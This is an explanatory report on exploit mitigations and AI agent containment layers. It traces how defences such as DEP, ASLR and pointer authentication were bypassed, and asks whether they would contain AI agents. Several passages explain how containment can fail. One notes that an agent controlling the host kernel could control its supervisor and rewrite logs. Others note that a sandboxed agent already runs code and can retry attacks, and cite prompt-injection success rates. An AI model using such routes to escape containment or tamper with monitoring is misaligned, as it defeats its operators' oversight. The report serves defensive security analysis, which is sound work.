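# Will Defences Hardened Against Human Attackers Hold Against Exploits Written by AI Models?

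## What are exploit mitigations and AI containment layers, and what counts as holding?

An exploit mitigation is a defence in an operating system, a compiler or a processor that makes flaws in software harder to attack without removing them. A containment layer is a barrier between an AI agent (a language model that runs commands and uses tools on its own) and the systems its operator does not want it to reach. Containment layers such as containers and virtual machines are mostly software, so they can have flaws like any other program, and mitigations help stop an attacker from using those flaws to escape. Engineers built and tuned most of these defences with human attackers in mind.

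### A flaw, an attack and two kinds of remedy

Suppose a C program stores a user's name in a buffer, a block of memory that here holds 16 bytes, and the programmer forgot to check the length of the input. A 40-character name runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever lies next to it. That can include the return address, the location where the processor continues once the current part of the program finishes. If the extra characters are random, the program jumps to a meaningless address and crashes.

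The missing length check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to make the program do something its owner forbids. An exploit is a working attack on that flaw, in this case an input whose excess bytes make the processor run instructions the attacker chose. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work, and many flaws crash a program without ever giving anyone control of it.

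A patch adds the missing check and removes the vulnerability from every machine that installs it. But maintainers can only patch a flaw they know about. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the maintainers when someone finds or uses it. A known vulnerability, or n-day, already has a public description and usually a patch, though many machines may still lack it. A mitigation leaves the flaw in place but is meant to make the overflow end in a crash instead of a takeover. *Exploit Mitigations*, a university lecture (Polychronakis, 2023), describes this approach as assuming a vulnerability exists and making it harder to exploit. A mitigation can therefore help against flaws nobody has found yet.

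In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues explained in 2013 why eliminating such flaws altogether was not feasible. C and C++ leave length checks to the programmer, and nobody was going to rewrite billions of lines of existing code in safer languages. Tools can add the checks automatically, but this slows programs down. One tool, SoftBound, slowed them by 67% on average, and the survey found that protections that slowed programs by more than about 10% tended not to be widely adopted. So the mitigations in everyday use are the ones that slowed programs little enough to be deployed, rather than the strongest ones researchers had designed.

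### The main mitigations

One of the oldest common defences is the stack canary, a secret random value that the program places between the buffer and the return address. The program checks this value before using the return address and shuts down if the value has changed. An overlong name has to overwrite the canary to reach the address. A flaw that lets the attacker write directly to the address, or read the canary first, defeats the check.

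Non-executable memory (Data Execution Prevention, or DEP, on Windows) marks regions of memory that hold data so that the processor will not run anything stored there. An attacker can still type machine instructions into the name field, but they will not execute. Code reuse, in which the attacker strings together fragments of the program's own code, is still possible.

Address space layout randomisation, or ASLR, loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker who wants to reuse code does not know where it is. How much this helps depends on the number of possible positions. *Mitigations* (Payer, 2018) reports that Linux with an early set of hardening patches had 19 bits of randomness for the stack, or about 524,000 positions, but only 8 bits, or 256 positions, for some other regions. An attacker who can keep guessing will get through 256 positions quickly.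 A second flaw that leaks a memory address removes the need to guess.

Control-flow integrity restricts where a program may jump. The compiler works out the legitimate destinations in advance, and the running program checks each computed jump against them. Return addresses need separate treatment because a function may have many legitimate callers. Some systems therefore keep protected copies of return addresses on a shadow stack and check each return against them.

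Pointer authentication, a feature of many Arm processors, attaches a short cryptographic signature to a pointer, which is a stored memory address. The processor checks the signature before using the pointer. If an attacker overwrites the pointer without knowing the secret key, the new pointer will almost always fail the check.

Memory tagging acts earlier. The processor gives each small block of memory a tag, gives the same tag to pointers that may use the block, and compares the two at every access. In the example, the overflow would reach a block with a different tag, and the program would stop before the return address changed. Arm's version has 16 possible tags, so a stray access to a randomly tagged block has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching.

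Several of these defences depend on a secret or on chance. Szekeres and colleagues distinguish such probabilistic protections, which always leave an attack some chance of success, from deterministic ones, which can reduce that chance to zero for the attacks they cover. The distinction matters more as attempts become easier to make.

### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Mitigations are meant to stop an attacker from taking over a program, while isolation limits what the attacker can reach after a takeover. Most isolation depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Ordinary programs use these by making requests to the kernel, known as system calls.

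An application sandbox restricts what one program can access. For example, it may allow the program to use only certain folders and a short list of system calls, with no network access. Web browsers run the code of web pages this way. The sandboxed program still uses the same kernel as everything else on the machine.

A container gives a group of programs its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running processes, so that they appear to have a machine to themselves. But the container still shares the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in isolation, notes that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them.

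A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. To take over the host, an attacker who controls that kernel also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the code that imitates disks and network cards. Micro-VMs such as Firecracker keep that code to a minimum, which leaves less to attack.

Vendors promise to fix bypasses of some of these defences but not others. Microsoft, for example, publishes its criteria for deciding which reported Windows flaws get a security update. A flaw that breaks a "security boundary", such as the kernel, the application sandbox or the virtual machine, normally gets one if it is severe enough. DEP, ASLR and Microsoft's form of control-flow integrity are on a separate list of defence-in-depth features. Bypasses of these get no update by default, because an attacker can't use one without a separate vulnerability.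 A third list covers things people commonly mistake for boundaries, including Windows containers that share a kernel. For mutually hostile tenants, Microsoft recommends containers that run inside a virtual machine. These lists reflect Microsoft's maintenance policy and don't measure how strong each defence is.

### What stands between an agent and the outside world

The model usually runs in a data centre, and the program that carries out its commands needs containing. A well-protected deployment has roughly the following layers, listed from that program outwards. They follow *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, though few deployments use all of them.

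| Layer | What enforces it | What it shares with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around the agent's process | Host kernel | The kernel, with any container on the same machine |
| Container | Host kernel | The kernel, with process sandboxes and other containers |
| gVisor, a program that answers most system calls itself | gVisor, with limited use of the host kernel | The host kernel, but behind an extra step |
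| Virtual machine | Hypervisor and processor | The hypervisor and hardware, with other virtual machines |
| Proxy that allows only listed internet domains | A program outside the agent's boundary | The host, if the proxy runs there |
| Cloud firewall | The cloud provider's network | Nothing on the agent's own machine |

In the arrangement Anthropic recommends, the container or virtual machine has no network connection of its own, only a channel to the proxy. Besides filtering traffic, the proxy holds the passwords and keys and adds them to approved requests, so a hijacked agent has no credentials to steal.

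Set-ups differ in how much of the agent they contain. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, the built-in sandbox covers the shell commands the agent runs, while its file tools and plug-ins run directly on the user's machine. Other set-ups enclose the whole process. *SideKernel*, a 2026 paper on sandboxing coding agents on Apple computers, reports that, anecdotally, most users of such agents run no sandbox.

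Counting layers can mislead, because layers that share a component can fail together. If two layers each have a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in a hundred. If both rely on one kernel, and a kernel flaw is the main way either could fail, that chance is close to one in ten. A process sandbox inside a container is an example of this second case. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a count for Claude Cowork, a desktop product that runs the agent's code in a virtual machine. Only two of its six main isolation mechanisms sit outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive an agent that gained full control inside.

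The same problem affects the component that supervises the agent. OpenShell, an agent runtime from Nvidia, runs a small broker process next to the agent. The broker intercepts the agent's network calls and passes them to a supervisor, which decides whether to allow them. The supervisor can run in a separate container, but if the two containers share a host, an agent that takes over the host's kernel controls its own supervisor and can rewrite the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) moves the supervisor into a second virtual machine, which processor hardware separates from both the agent's machine and the host. In the prototype, this cut data throughput between agent and supervisor by 51–70%. The two machines still share a processor and its firmware, which the design has to trust, and *Airlock* does not claim to close every covert channel. Full independence would require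 separate hardware, and even then the layers might share a flaw if they ran the same software.

### Four things people mean by "the defence failed"

A bypass of a mitigation is a demonstrated way to exploit a vulnerability while the mitigation is active. In the weakest sense, a mitigation has failed once somebody publishes a bypass. That bypass may have taken an expert months, work on only one version of one program, and never have harmed anyone. Publication also depends on who is looking and who pays. Microsoft (2018) had offered rewards for bypasses since 2013 to learn from them, and in June 2018 it removed its control-flow defence from the eligible targets. Changes like that affect how many bypasses are published, even if the defence is as strong as before.

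A mitigation is bypassed in a stronger sense when the bypass is used in real attacks, because this shows that it works outside a laboratory and that someone thought it worth the effort. Polychronakis points to an attack on Adobe Reader, found in the wild, that relied entirely on code reuse and so never needed to run instructions from data memory. The record of real attacks is also biased, since it contains only those that defenders noticed.

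A bypass becomes routine when attackers include it by default and the mitigation adds little more than a standard extra step. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) separately scores the effort of working out an attack for the first time and the effort of repeating it, which can be far smaller once a script is on the internet. The effort of repeating an attack usually matters most to the owner of an ordinary system, but the initial effort may matter more to the operator of a frontier AI model, because a capable agent might work out an attack nobody has published.

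An attacker can also bypass a defence without triggering it. In the buffer example, the memory next to the name might hold a variable that records whether the user is an administrator. Changing that variable gives the attacker new powers, but every jump in the program stays legitimate, so control-flow integrity doesn't stop it. Containment can be bypassed in a similar way. In one case Anthropic describes, files left a working sandbox through an internet domain that the filter was right to allow. *SoK*, a more recent survey of memory defences by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, uses "fragility" to mean a defence's tendency to fail when assumptions about its surroundings stop being true. In one of its examples, developers took a C++ program protected by control-flow integrity and rewrote parts of it in Rust, a safer language. Each measure works alone, but combining them opened a gap in the program's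 protection.

The same defence can fail in one of these senses years before it fails in another. Bypass lag, the time from a mitigation's deployment to its bypass, therefore means little unless we specify the kind of bypass. A mitigation may keep stopping most attacks long after a bypass is published, or become irrelevant without any published bypass because attackers found an easier route.

### Holding against whom

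An adaptive attacker knows which defences are in place and changes method to suit them. A test against this kind of attacker gives much stronger evidence than a test against attacks that existed before the defence did. Tests often start with those older attacks, which fail and make the defence look good. Jacobs and colleagues base their analysis on a demanding version of the adaptive attacker, who has the program's source code and can run the program as often as they like while searching for errors. Anyone with a computer could realistically do this with widely used open-source software such as the Linux kernel.

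Attackers can succeed through persistence as well as skill. Anthropic reports that malicious instructions hidden in content got past Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, and in about 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. This measures the model's own resistance to manipulation, not a containment layer, but the same arithmetic applies. A hundred independent tries at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time, so repetition alone could account for the whole increase. A defence that stops 99.9% of single attempts can therefore still fail about one time in twenty when an attacker makes 100 attempts.

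Security evaluators have long specified how capable an attacker a defence is claimed to withstand. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ask what it would take to protect a given asset against adversaries at each of five levels of capability. Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating security products, uses four levels: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High. Evaluators rate an attack on this scale by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. A product can pass at one level despite a known flaw that only a stronger attacker could exploit, which evaluators record as a "residual vulnerability".

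Under the standard's general scoring, an attack that takes more than six months earns 19 points for time, and one that takes under a week earns 1 (summarised by the industry body GlobalPlatform, 2026). Needing several kinds of expert adds up to 8 points, while a layman adds none. On those two factors, an attack that takes a team of several kinds of specialist more than six months scores 27. If a tool lets a layman do the same work in a few days, the score falls to 1, although the product hasn't changed. The standard already allows for this in a general way, noting that attack tools on the internet can raise an attacker's capability. But it has no obvious way to score an attacker who runs a thousand copies of the same expert at once. The elapsed time is then short, the total effort is enormous, and the person in charge may know very little.

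## How long did past mitigations last once attackers adapted to them?

Researchers usually published a bypass for a new mitigation within months or a few years. For most of the older mitigations, they did so before ordinary computers had them. Known real attacks using a bypass came years later. Vendors still ship all nine mitigations in the table below in some form.

"First wide deployment" is when a major product first shipped the defence to ordinary users, often years before most software used it. "Not established" means the event may have happened, but public evidence does not settle the date.

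| Mitigation | Proposed | First wide deployment | First published bypass | First known use in real attacks | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable stack | April 1997, as a Linux patch | 2003–2004, as part of broader non-executable memory | August 1997: reuse of library code | Not established for the Linux patch | Part of standard non-executable memory |
| Stack canary | December 1997 | From 2002 | May 2000: changing a neighbouring pointer | March 2007: code the canary did not cover | Standard |
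| ASLR | July 2001 | 2003–2007 | December 2001: addresses visible to local users | September 2010: one library at a fixed address | Standard |
| Windows Data Execution Prevention | 2000, in a Linux patch | August 2004 | January 2005; a general method in October 2005 | November 2008: the Conficker worm | Standard |
| Coarse control-flow integrity | 2013 | November 2014 | May 2014: attacks built from permitted jumps | Not established | In use, with stricter checks on some systems |
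| Pointer authentication | 2016 | September 2018 | February 2019: weaknesses in Apple's version | By 2023: spyware on iPhones | Standard on Apple devices |
| Memory tagging in phones | 2018 | October 2023, as an option | March 2024: a flaw outside the tag checks | Not established | Optional on some Android phones |
| V8 heap sandbox | 2021 | About 2022; no longer experimental from April 2024 | Before April 2024 | Not established | On by default in Chrome |
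| Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement | September 2025 | September 2025 | Not established | Not established | On by default in iPhone 17 models |

### Stack protection and randomisation

The first defence in the table is unusually well documented because its author also published the first attack on it. The stack is the region of memory that holds return addresses and short-lived data, such as the name buffer in the earlier example. On 12 April 1997, Solar Designer (the pseudonym of the programmer Alexander Peslyak) released a patch that stopped the processor from running anything stored on the stack (*Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec permission*). After a day of use, the patch seemed to block the exploits without breaking anything else.

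A way around the non-executable stack patch was public within eight weeks of its release. Solar Designer (1997), in *Non-executable stack patch*, told Linux developers on 6 June that an attacker could use return-into-libc, which sends the program into its own standard library instead of into injected code. Solar Designer (1997) published a working exploit in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* on 10 August, 120 days after the patch. That message also contained a fix, which Rafal Wojtczuk circumvented 173 days later, on 30 January 1998.

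In a short list of questions and answers, Solar Designer, who wrote the patch, said that it could be bypassed but was still worth using. In June 1997 he had argued that a remote attacker needs to know the exact version of the victim's library, because a wrong guess crashes the victim's web browser and the victim may not come back for a second try. In *Re*, a reply to Wojtczuk on the same mailing list, der Mouse (1998) admired the new attack but remarked on how elaborate it was.

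A complete published technique for defeating stack canaries took longer to appear, though possible weaknesses were identified almost immediately. Crispin Cowan announced the first canary system, StackGuard, on 18 December 1997, and Tim Newsham posted possible weaknesses the next day, according to a timeline of nearly 150 attacks, defences and related events in *Memory Corruption Attacks* (Meer, 2010). The hacker magazine *Phrack* published detailed bypass techniques in May 2000, about 28 months after the announcement. Microsoft added a similar check to its compiler in February 2002, and the security firm Cigital published a flaw in it one day later. Cigital said its methods were "neither novel nor do they require exceptional expertise". David Litchfield published several more bypasses the following year in *Defeating the Stack Based Buffer Overflow Prevention Mechanism of Microsoft Windows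 2003*.

In March 2007, attackers exploited a gap in Microsoft's version of canaries through a flaw in how Windows handled animated cursors. To save time, the compiler added canaries only where its rules called for them, and the vulnerable code had none. The attackers therefore did not have to defeat a canary, much as in the control-flow integrity example in the previous section.

Even so, attacks on the stack became much less important. Batchelder, Lambert and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, examined Microsoft flaws that let an attacker run code remotely and were known to have been exploited. Stack corruption accounted for 54.2% of these flaws in 2007 and 5.0% in 2013. Batchelder and colleagues suggest that the share fell because canaries and related defences spread and because better tools found such flaws before release. Over the same period, attackers turned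 to use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Canaries do not stop these attacks. Canaries therefore seem to have worked well for more than a decade after the first published bypass, though part of their effect was to push attackers towards other kinds of flaw.

Address space layout randomisation has a similar history. The PaX project, a set of security patches for Linux, introduced it in July 2001, and by December Wojtczuk, writing as Nergal, had shown weaknesses in it. *Memory Errors*, by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, explains that somebody with an account on the machine could look up the addresses that were meant to be secret. In July 2002 another *Phrack* article described how to make a program leak them.

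In October 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues measured how long randomisation would hold against plain guessing on a 32-bit Linux system. Only 16 bits of the relevant address were random, giving 65,536 possible positions. The target, the Apache web server, replaced each crashed worker process with another that had the same memory layout, so the attacker could rule out one position after another. That takes 32,768 attempts on average, and the attack succeeded in an average of 216 seconds, or about 150 attempts a second. Each additional random bit doubles the time. Twelve more bits, which a 64-bit machine can provide, would raise the average to about ten days at the same speed.

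That paper came out before most people had ASLR. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *ASLR*, a critical history of the defence, OpenBSD randomised libraries from November 2003, Linux turned randomisation on by default in 2005, and FreeBSD did not do so until 2023. Windows Vista brought ASLR to ordinary Windows users in January 2007. About 18 months later, Sotirov and Dowd showed that Vista's protections were particularly ineffective in web browsers, where an attacker's page can influence how the browser arranges its memory.

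The earliest clear case of a real attack bypassing address space layout randomisation (ASLR) on Windows dates from September 2010, more than three and a half years after Vista was released with it. Microsoft's *Use EMET 2.0 to block Adobe Reader and Acrobat 0-day exploit* (2010) describes the exploit, which targeted Adobe Reader and depended on a single library whose developers had not turned randomisation on. ASLR is still standard, although pipacs, the PaX developer who coined the term, wrote in 2013 that it "was always meant to be a temporary measure".

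### Data Execution Prevention under each meaning of failure

Data Execution Prevention (DEP), the Windows form of non-executable memory, has enough dated milestones for a full calculation. It arrived with Windows XP Service Pack 2, which Microsoft released to computer manufacturers on 6 August 2004 (Microsoft, 2004). The lags below are counted from that day.

| What counts as failure | Event | Date | Lag |
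|---|---|---|---|
| The basic technique is public | Return-into-libc exploit for Linux | 10 August 1997 | Minus 7 years |
| Somebody announces a bypass | Anisimov's paper on Service Pack 2 | 29 January 2005 | 176 days |
| A general method is public | Paper by skape and Skywing | 2 October 2005 | 422 days |
| Researchers show that code reuse can perform any computation | Return-oriented programming | 2007 | About 3 years |
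| A real attack uses a bypass | Conficker worm | November 2008 | 4.3 years |
| Bypasses are common in new exploits | Microsoft's sample of exploits | January 2012 to February 2014 | 7.4 to 9.5 years |

All the rows concern DEP, but the time it lasted differs by more than 16 years between the first row and the last, depending on how failure is defined. DEP hasn't failed yet under the strictest definition, which counts it as failed only once it no longer adds any protection.

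The lag in the first row is negative because the main weakness of Microsoft's DEP had been public for seven years when it shipped. Solar Designer's 1997 method worked against non-executable memory in general and only had to be adapted to Windows. Anisimov (2005) announced a way to defeat both DEP and the new protections for the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs. Eight months later, skape and Skywing (2005) published a method meant to work with many different exploits in *Bypassing Windows Hardware-enforced Data Execution Prevention*. It made a program turn DEP off through a facility built into Windows. Microsoft had included that facility so that older software would keep running, and the two researchers called it a concession to compatibility and not a careless error. They noted that randomised addresses would get in the way of the method, but Windows did not have those until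 2007.

Earlier attacks reused whole library functions, which limited what an attacker could do. Return-oriented programming removed that limit by chaining short fragments of existing code. Sebastian Krahmer described the technique in 2005, and in 2007 Shacham showed that such chains could carry out any computation. Blocking injected code therefore did not by itself limit what an attacker could make a program do.

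Even so, attackers were slow to adopt the general method for bypassing DEP. Two years after it appeared, DEP still stopped an exploit from Metasploit, a free collection of exploits. Werth (2007) reported this to the Metasploit mailing list in October 2007, in *How Secure is Windows Hardware-enforced Data Execution Prevention*. Werth had read the skape and Skywing paper and wondered whether Metasploit could be changed to use the bypass automatically.

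The Conficker worm bypassed Data Execution Prevention (DEP) in 2008. Bui and Hoang's *How Conficker makes use of MS08-067* shows that the worm switched DEP off in the Windows service it attacked and then ran its own code. The memory addresses it used for different versions of Windows matched those in Metasploit, a public exploit toolkit, which suggests that its creators copied them. Symantec's *The Downadup Codex*, which uses another name for Conficker, dates the worm's appearance to about 21 November 2008, just over four weeks after Microsoft patched the underlying flaw. Symantec later counted more than three million internet addresses with infected machines. A general bypass for DEP had been public for three years by then, but once a reliable exploit was in a public toolkit, attackers needed only weeks to build a worm around it. Conficker is the earliest well-documented case, though there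 may have been earlier ones.

Bypasses were still not routine in January 2010. Microsoft's *Reports of DEP being bypassed* (2010) described a newly exploited flaw in Internet Explorer. A commercial exploit for it could defeat DEP in Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP, but every real attack Microsoft had seen targeted the much older version 6. The Adobe Reader attack in September used return-oriented programming. That month, the Honeynet Project's *Is that PDF so scary?* (2010) said attackers had used the technique before. Securelist's *Adobe Reader zero-day attack* linked its spread to the growing use of Windows 7. Attackers had less reason to learn the technique while most potential victims ran systems that didn't require it.

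Batchelder and colleagues provide the best evidence for the last row. They grouped exploits found against Microsoft products between January 2012 and February 2014 by technique, and several of the main groups were bypasses of DEP and ASLR. The date of this milestone is the least certain, because bypasses may have become common before January 2012. Having to get past both defences also made exploits harder and more expensive to develop, which Batchelder and colleagues think is probably a major reason why researchers were finding fewer new ones.

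The choice of starting date can matter as much as the choice of event. On Windows XP, DEP covered only system programs and applications that opted in, and most Intel processors of the time lacked the necessary hardware. Internet Explorer first enabled it by default in version 8, released in March 2009. For someone browsing the web on Windows XP, March 2009 is a more sensible starting point than August 2004. A working commercial bypass appeared about ten months after March 2009, and the general method had been public for more than three years before Internet Explorer enabled DEP by default.

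Adoption by other companies was slower still. TaoSecurity's *Secunia Survey of DEP and ASLR* (2010) reports that developers had adopted DEP slowly and unevenly, and that almost all vendors had implemented ASLR improperly. Dark Reading's *Most Windows Applications Use Microsoft's DEP* describes a Microsoft survey of 41 popular applications, in which most used DEP but only about a third used ASLR. So for some of the years that these defences appear to have lasted, attackers could choose a program that didn't have them.

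### Defences since 2013

Later designers knew this history, and by then attackers and academic researchers routinely looked for bypasses. Control-flow integrity dates from 2005, but its precise form slowed programs down. In 2013 researchers proposed faster, coarser versions that sorted all legitimate jump destinations into a few large groups and allowed a jump to anything in the right group. In May 2014 *Out of Control*, by Enes Göktaş and colleagues, presented attacks built entirely from jumps that these rules permit. Two more papers that August, *Stitching the Gadgets* and *ROP is Still Dangerous*, reached similar conclusions about coarse designs and related defences. Microsoft shipped its own version, Control Flow Guard, in November 2014. Its rules differed from those of the academic designs, so the published attacks did not automatically work against it, but the general weakness was known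 before Control Flow Guard reached users.

Pointer authentication is one of the few defences here whose first published bypass clearly came after deployment. Apple introduced it in the iPhones of September 2018. About five months later, in February 2019, Brandon Azad of Google's Project Zero published several weaknesses in Apple's implementation. In June 2022, Joseph Ravichandran and colleagues published the better-known PACMAN attack. They found that when Apple's M1 processor executed instructions ahead of time, it could reveal whether a guessed signature was right without a wrong guess causing a crash. Trying all 65,536 possible signatures took under three minutes. In 2023, less than five years after the first phones with the feature, the security company Kaspersky reported that spyware used against iPhones included a bypass for pointer authentication.

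Memory tagging became available to phone users in October 2023, as a developer setting on Google's Pixel 8. In March 2024 a researcher at GitHub took over the kernel of a Pixel 8 with tagging switched on, using a flaw in the driver for the graphics processor, whose memory accesses were not checked against the tags. TikTag, a paper by Juhee Kim and colleagues, followed in June. It showed how to learn the secret tags from a side effect of the processor's speculative execution, with a success rate above 95% in under four seconds. An attacker who knows the tags can make a stray memory access pass the tag check almost every time.

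The V8 heap sandbox is a defence in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Its designers assume that attackers will keep finding memory flaws in V8, so the sandbox is meant to confine the damage to one reserved region of memory. Google's developers proposed it in 2021 and stopped calling it experimental in April 2024, when they also began paying rewards for bypasses. Researchers had already published bypasses by then, but those give little evidence about the finished version, so April 2024 is the fairer starting point for measuring how long attackers took to bypass it.

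Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, which arrived with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, combines memory tagging with memory allocation designed to make flaws harder to exploit. Apple also added protection for the tags against attacks like TikTag. In its own adaptive tests, Apple tried to rebuild exploit chains from recent years and reported that it could not restore them by swapping in new flaws.

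### How far the record can be trusted

Some of the dates in published histories are wrong, and small errors matter when a lag is only a few months long. Van der Veen and colleagues place Windows XP Service Pack 2 in August 2005, a year too late. That date would shorten the lag before the general DEP bypass from 14 months to about two. The isopenbsdsecu.re history dates the non-executable stack patch to July 1998, which would put the first bypass almost a year before the patch it defeated. Solar Designer's original messages settle the patch's date. Meer complains of the field's poor record-keeping and warns that the timeline relies almost entirely on English-language sources.

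Famous bypasses distort the record further, sometimes by making a defence seem to have lasted longer than it did. Pointer authentication lasted three years and nine months if measured up to PACMAN, but five months if measured up to Azad's less famous work. Histories of hacking also list successful bypasses and omit failed exploits, so reports like Werth's, in which DEP worked, survive mostly by accident. The fall in stack attacks between 2007 and 2013 shows that not all of these defences collapsed at their first bypass, although a reader of Meer's timeline could conclude that they did.

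Private bypasses are missing from the record, which makes the recorded lags too long. In one case, part of the private history later came out. Meer reports that the PaX team knew attackers were privately exploiting a class of flaw in which the Linux kernel follows an empty pointer. The team released a defence in July 2006 and kept the announcement vague to avoid spreading the idea. The first public exploit of this kind for the kernel appeared in March 2007, so private use began at least seven months earlier. A researcher relying on public exploits would have wrongly concluded that the defence came before the attack.

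Exploit sellers have a financial reason to keep bypasses secret. Batchelder and colleagues note that they can earn more by offering one buyer exclusive access before a patch exists. The commercial DEP bypass of January 2010 is public knowledge only because its sellers gave it to security companies and government response teams. Attackers may therefore have beaten a defence before the first bypass was published.

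Young defences can look more durable than they are. Memory Integrity Enforcement was about 15 months old in early December 2026. When DEP was that age, in November 2005, a general bypass had been published, but the first known use of it in a real attack came three years later. The lack of known attacks on a defence this young is therefore weak evidence that it will last. Leaving out every defence that hasn't failed yet would also bias the average lifespan downward, because defences that fail quickly enter the average first.

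Many published bypasses need conditions that an ordinary attacker can't arrange. In 2010 Peter Vreugdenhil defeated both DEP and ASLR in Internet Explorer 8 at a hacking competition. HD Moore, who created Metasploit, said in Dark Reading's *Hacker Bypasses Windows 7 Anti-Exploit Features In IE 8 Hack* that reusing the method would require a new vulnerability and, in another application, one that gave the attacker similar control over memory. *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR*, a summary by a Microsoft employee named Roger, reports that in December 2010 the company's security researchers knew of exploits that got past both defences in browsers and other companies' applications, but of none that did so remotely against the services built into Windows.

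The number of attempts an attacker gets is another such condition. For the Internet Explorer flaw of January 2010, Microsoft estimated that against ASLR, an adapted exploit would succeed about 1.1% of the time and otherwise crash the browser. At that rate an attacker needs 63 attempts for an even chance of success, and few people would reopen a page that had crashed their browser dozens of times. By contrast, the Apache server in Shacham's experiment restarted its own processes and allowed about 150 attempts per second.

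PACMAN and TikTag both require the attacker to already be able to run code on the target machine, and PACMAN also needs a separate memory flaw, so many remote attackers can't use them. An AI agent in a sandbox already meets the first requirement, because its operator put it there to run code. If the operator lets it restart its own crashed programs, it may also get far more attempts than a malicious web page would. The lags from real attacks mostly come from attacks by outsiders trying to get in, so they may overstate how long the same defences would contain an agent that is already inside.

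## Which defences relied on attackers being few, slow and costly?

The defences that relied most on attackers being scarce make an attack tedious, or unlikely to work on any one try, but not impossible. Examples are coarse control-flow integrity and, where an attacker can keep guessing, address space layout randomisation (ASLR). Non-executable memory and virtual machines depend much less on how many attackers there are or how long they keep trying, because getting past them takes a different method or a further flaw. There is fairly good evidence that mitigations raised costs for human attackers, but those costs were largely for skilled labour, which models may make cheap.

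### Friction and hard barriers

Friction protects a system by making an attack slow, tedious or costly, while a hard barrier rules out a class of attack unless the attacker finds a further flaw. A commenter on *Randomizing the kernel* (2013), published by the Linux news site LWN, explained the difference in terms of retries. If an exploit fails against a defence based on chance, the attacker can run it again, or on more machines, and expect it to work eventually. If non-executable memory stops an exploit, running it again won't help, although another route might.

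The reader added that the distinction is practical. In theory anyone could guess a 128-bit encryption key, but nobody treats this as a real attack because there are far too many keys to try. A defence based on chance can therefore be as good as a hard barrier if there are enough possibilities or each wrong guess sets the attacker back enough.

| Defence | What gets an attacker past it | Type |
|---|---|---|
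| Non-executable memory | Reusing existing code, which it does not cover | Hard barrier, but a narrow one |
| Stack canary | Learning the secret value, or finding code without a canary | Mixed |
| ASLR for ordinary programs | A leaked address, a library at a fixed address, or repeated guessing | Mixed; friction where guesses are cheap |
| ASLR for the kernel | A leaked address; a wrong guess usually crashes the machine | Mixed |
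| Coarse control-flow integrity | Searching for useful jumps among the permitted ones | Friction |
| Precise control-flow integrity with a shadow stack | Changing data without changing any jump | Hard barrier for the jumps it covers |
| Pointer authentication | Learning or guessing a signature without causing a crash | Mixed |
| Memory tagging | A lucky match, a leaked tag, or hardware that skips the check | Mixed |
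| Sandbox or virtual machine | A further flaw in the kernel or hypervisor, or a mistake in the set-up | Hard barrier |

Most of the mixed cases depend on a secret. In a contribution to spender's *KASLR* (2013), an article about randomising the kernel's location, the PaX developer who invented ASLR set out two conditions for it to work. The attack must need memory addresses, and the attacker must be unable to learn them from a leak or by trying them all. While both conditions hold, ASLR is close to a hard barrier. Once an address leaks, ASLR may stop protecting the kernel, because one known address can reveal where the whole kernel sits.

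Software other than the program under attack can undermine ASLR. Microsoft's *When ASLR makes the difference* (2014) explains that a single library at a fixed address can cancel the benefit for an entire program. Attackers had repeatedly used one such library from Microsoft Office until Microsoft fixed it with an update. Two exploits discovered in early 2014, one for Flash and one for Internet Explorer 8, still relied on that library, so they would have failed on fully updated machines. But the Flash exploit could also use another unrandomised library, loaded by an old version of Java, so whether ASLR stopped it could depend on whether the computer's owner had updated Java.

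A mitigation's value after a bypass is found depends largely on how often attackers must repeat the work of bypassing it. Attackers got past Data Execution Prevention (DEP) through code reuse, which mostly had to be worked out once. After researchers had published the method and toolkits included working examples, later attackers could copy them. Bypassing address space layout randomisation (ASLR) more often takes repeated work, since a new exploit usually needs its own leak or its own unrandomised library. ASLR also restored some of DEP's value by hiding the code that attackers would reuse. Microsoft's *Software defense mitigating common exploitation techniques* (2013) makes the same case for using the two together.

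Control Flow Guard, Microsoft's form of control-flow integrity, did not protect return addresses, a gap that attackers could reuse from one exploit to the next. *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements* (Weston, 2016) listed this as a known limitation that Microsoft meant to address with new processor features. Microsoft had fixed several narrower bypasses one at a time.

### Did mitigations raise attackers' costs?

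In a report described in iTnews' *Security bleak for ageing Windows, IE*, Microsoft recommended mitigations as a cheap way to reduce an attacker's return on investment. Exploits did become more laborious. Weston's slides list four steps for a browser exploit from 2003 and eight for one from the mid-2010s. *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019) describes a move from easy stack overflows to "complex-and-expensive chains of multiple exploits".

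If exploits became more expensive, attackers should have exploited a smaller share of the available flaws. Weston counted the flaws Microsoft patched each year that let an attacker run code remotely or gain extra privileges, and how many of them were known to have been exploited within 30 days of the patch.

| Year of patch | Flaws patched | Flaws attackers exploited within 30 days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
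| 2006 | 121 | 24 | 20% |
| 2008 | 133 | 19 | 14% |
| 2010 | 218 | 61 | 28% |
| 2012 | 141 | 25 | 18% |
| 2015 | 414 | 18 | 4% |

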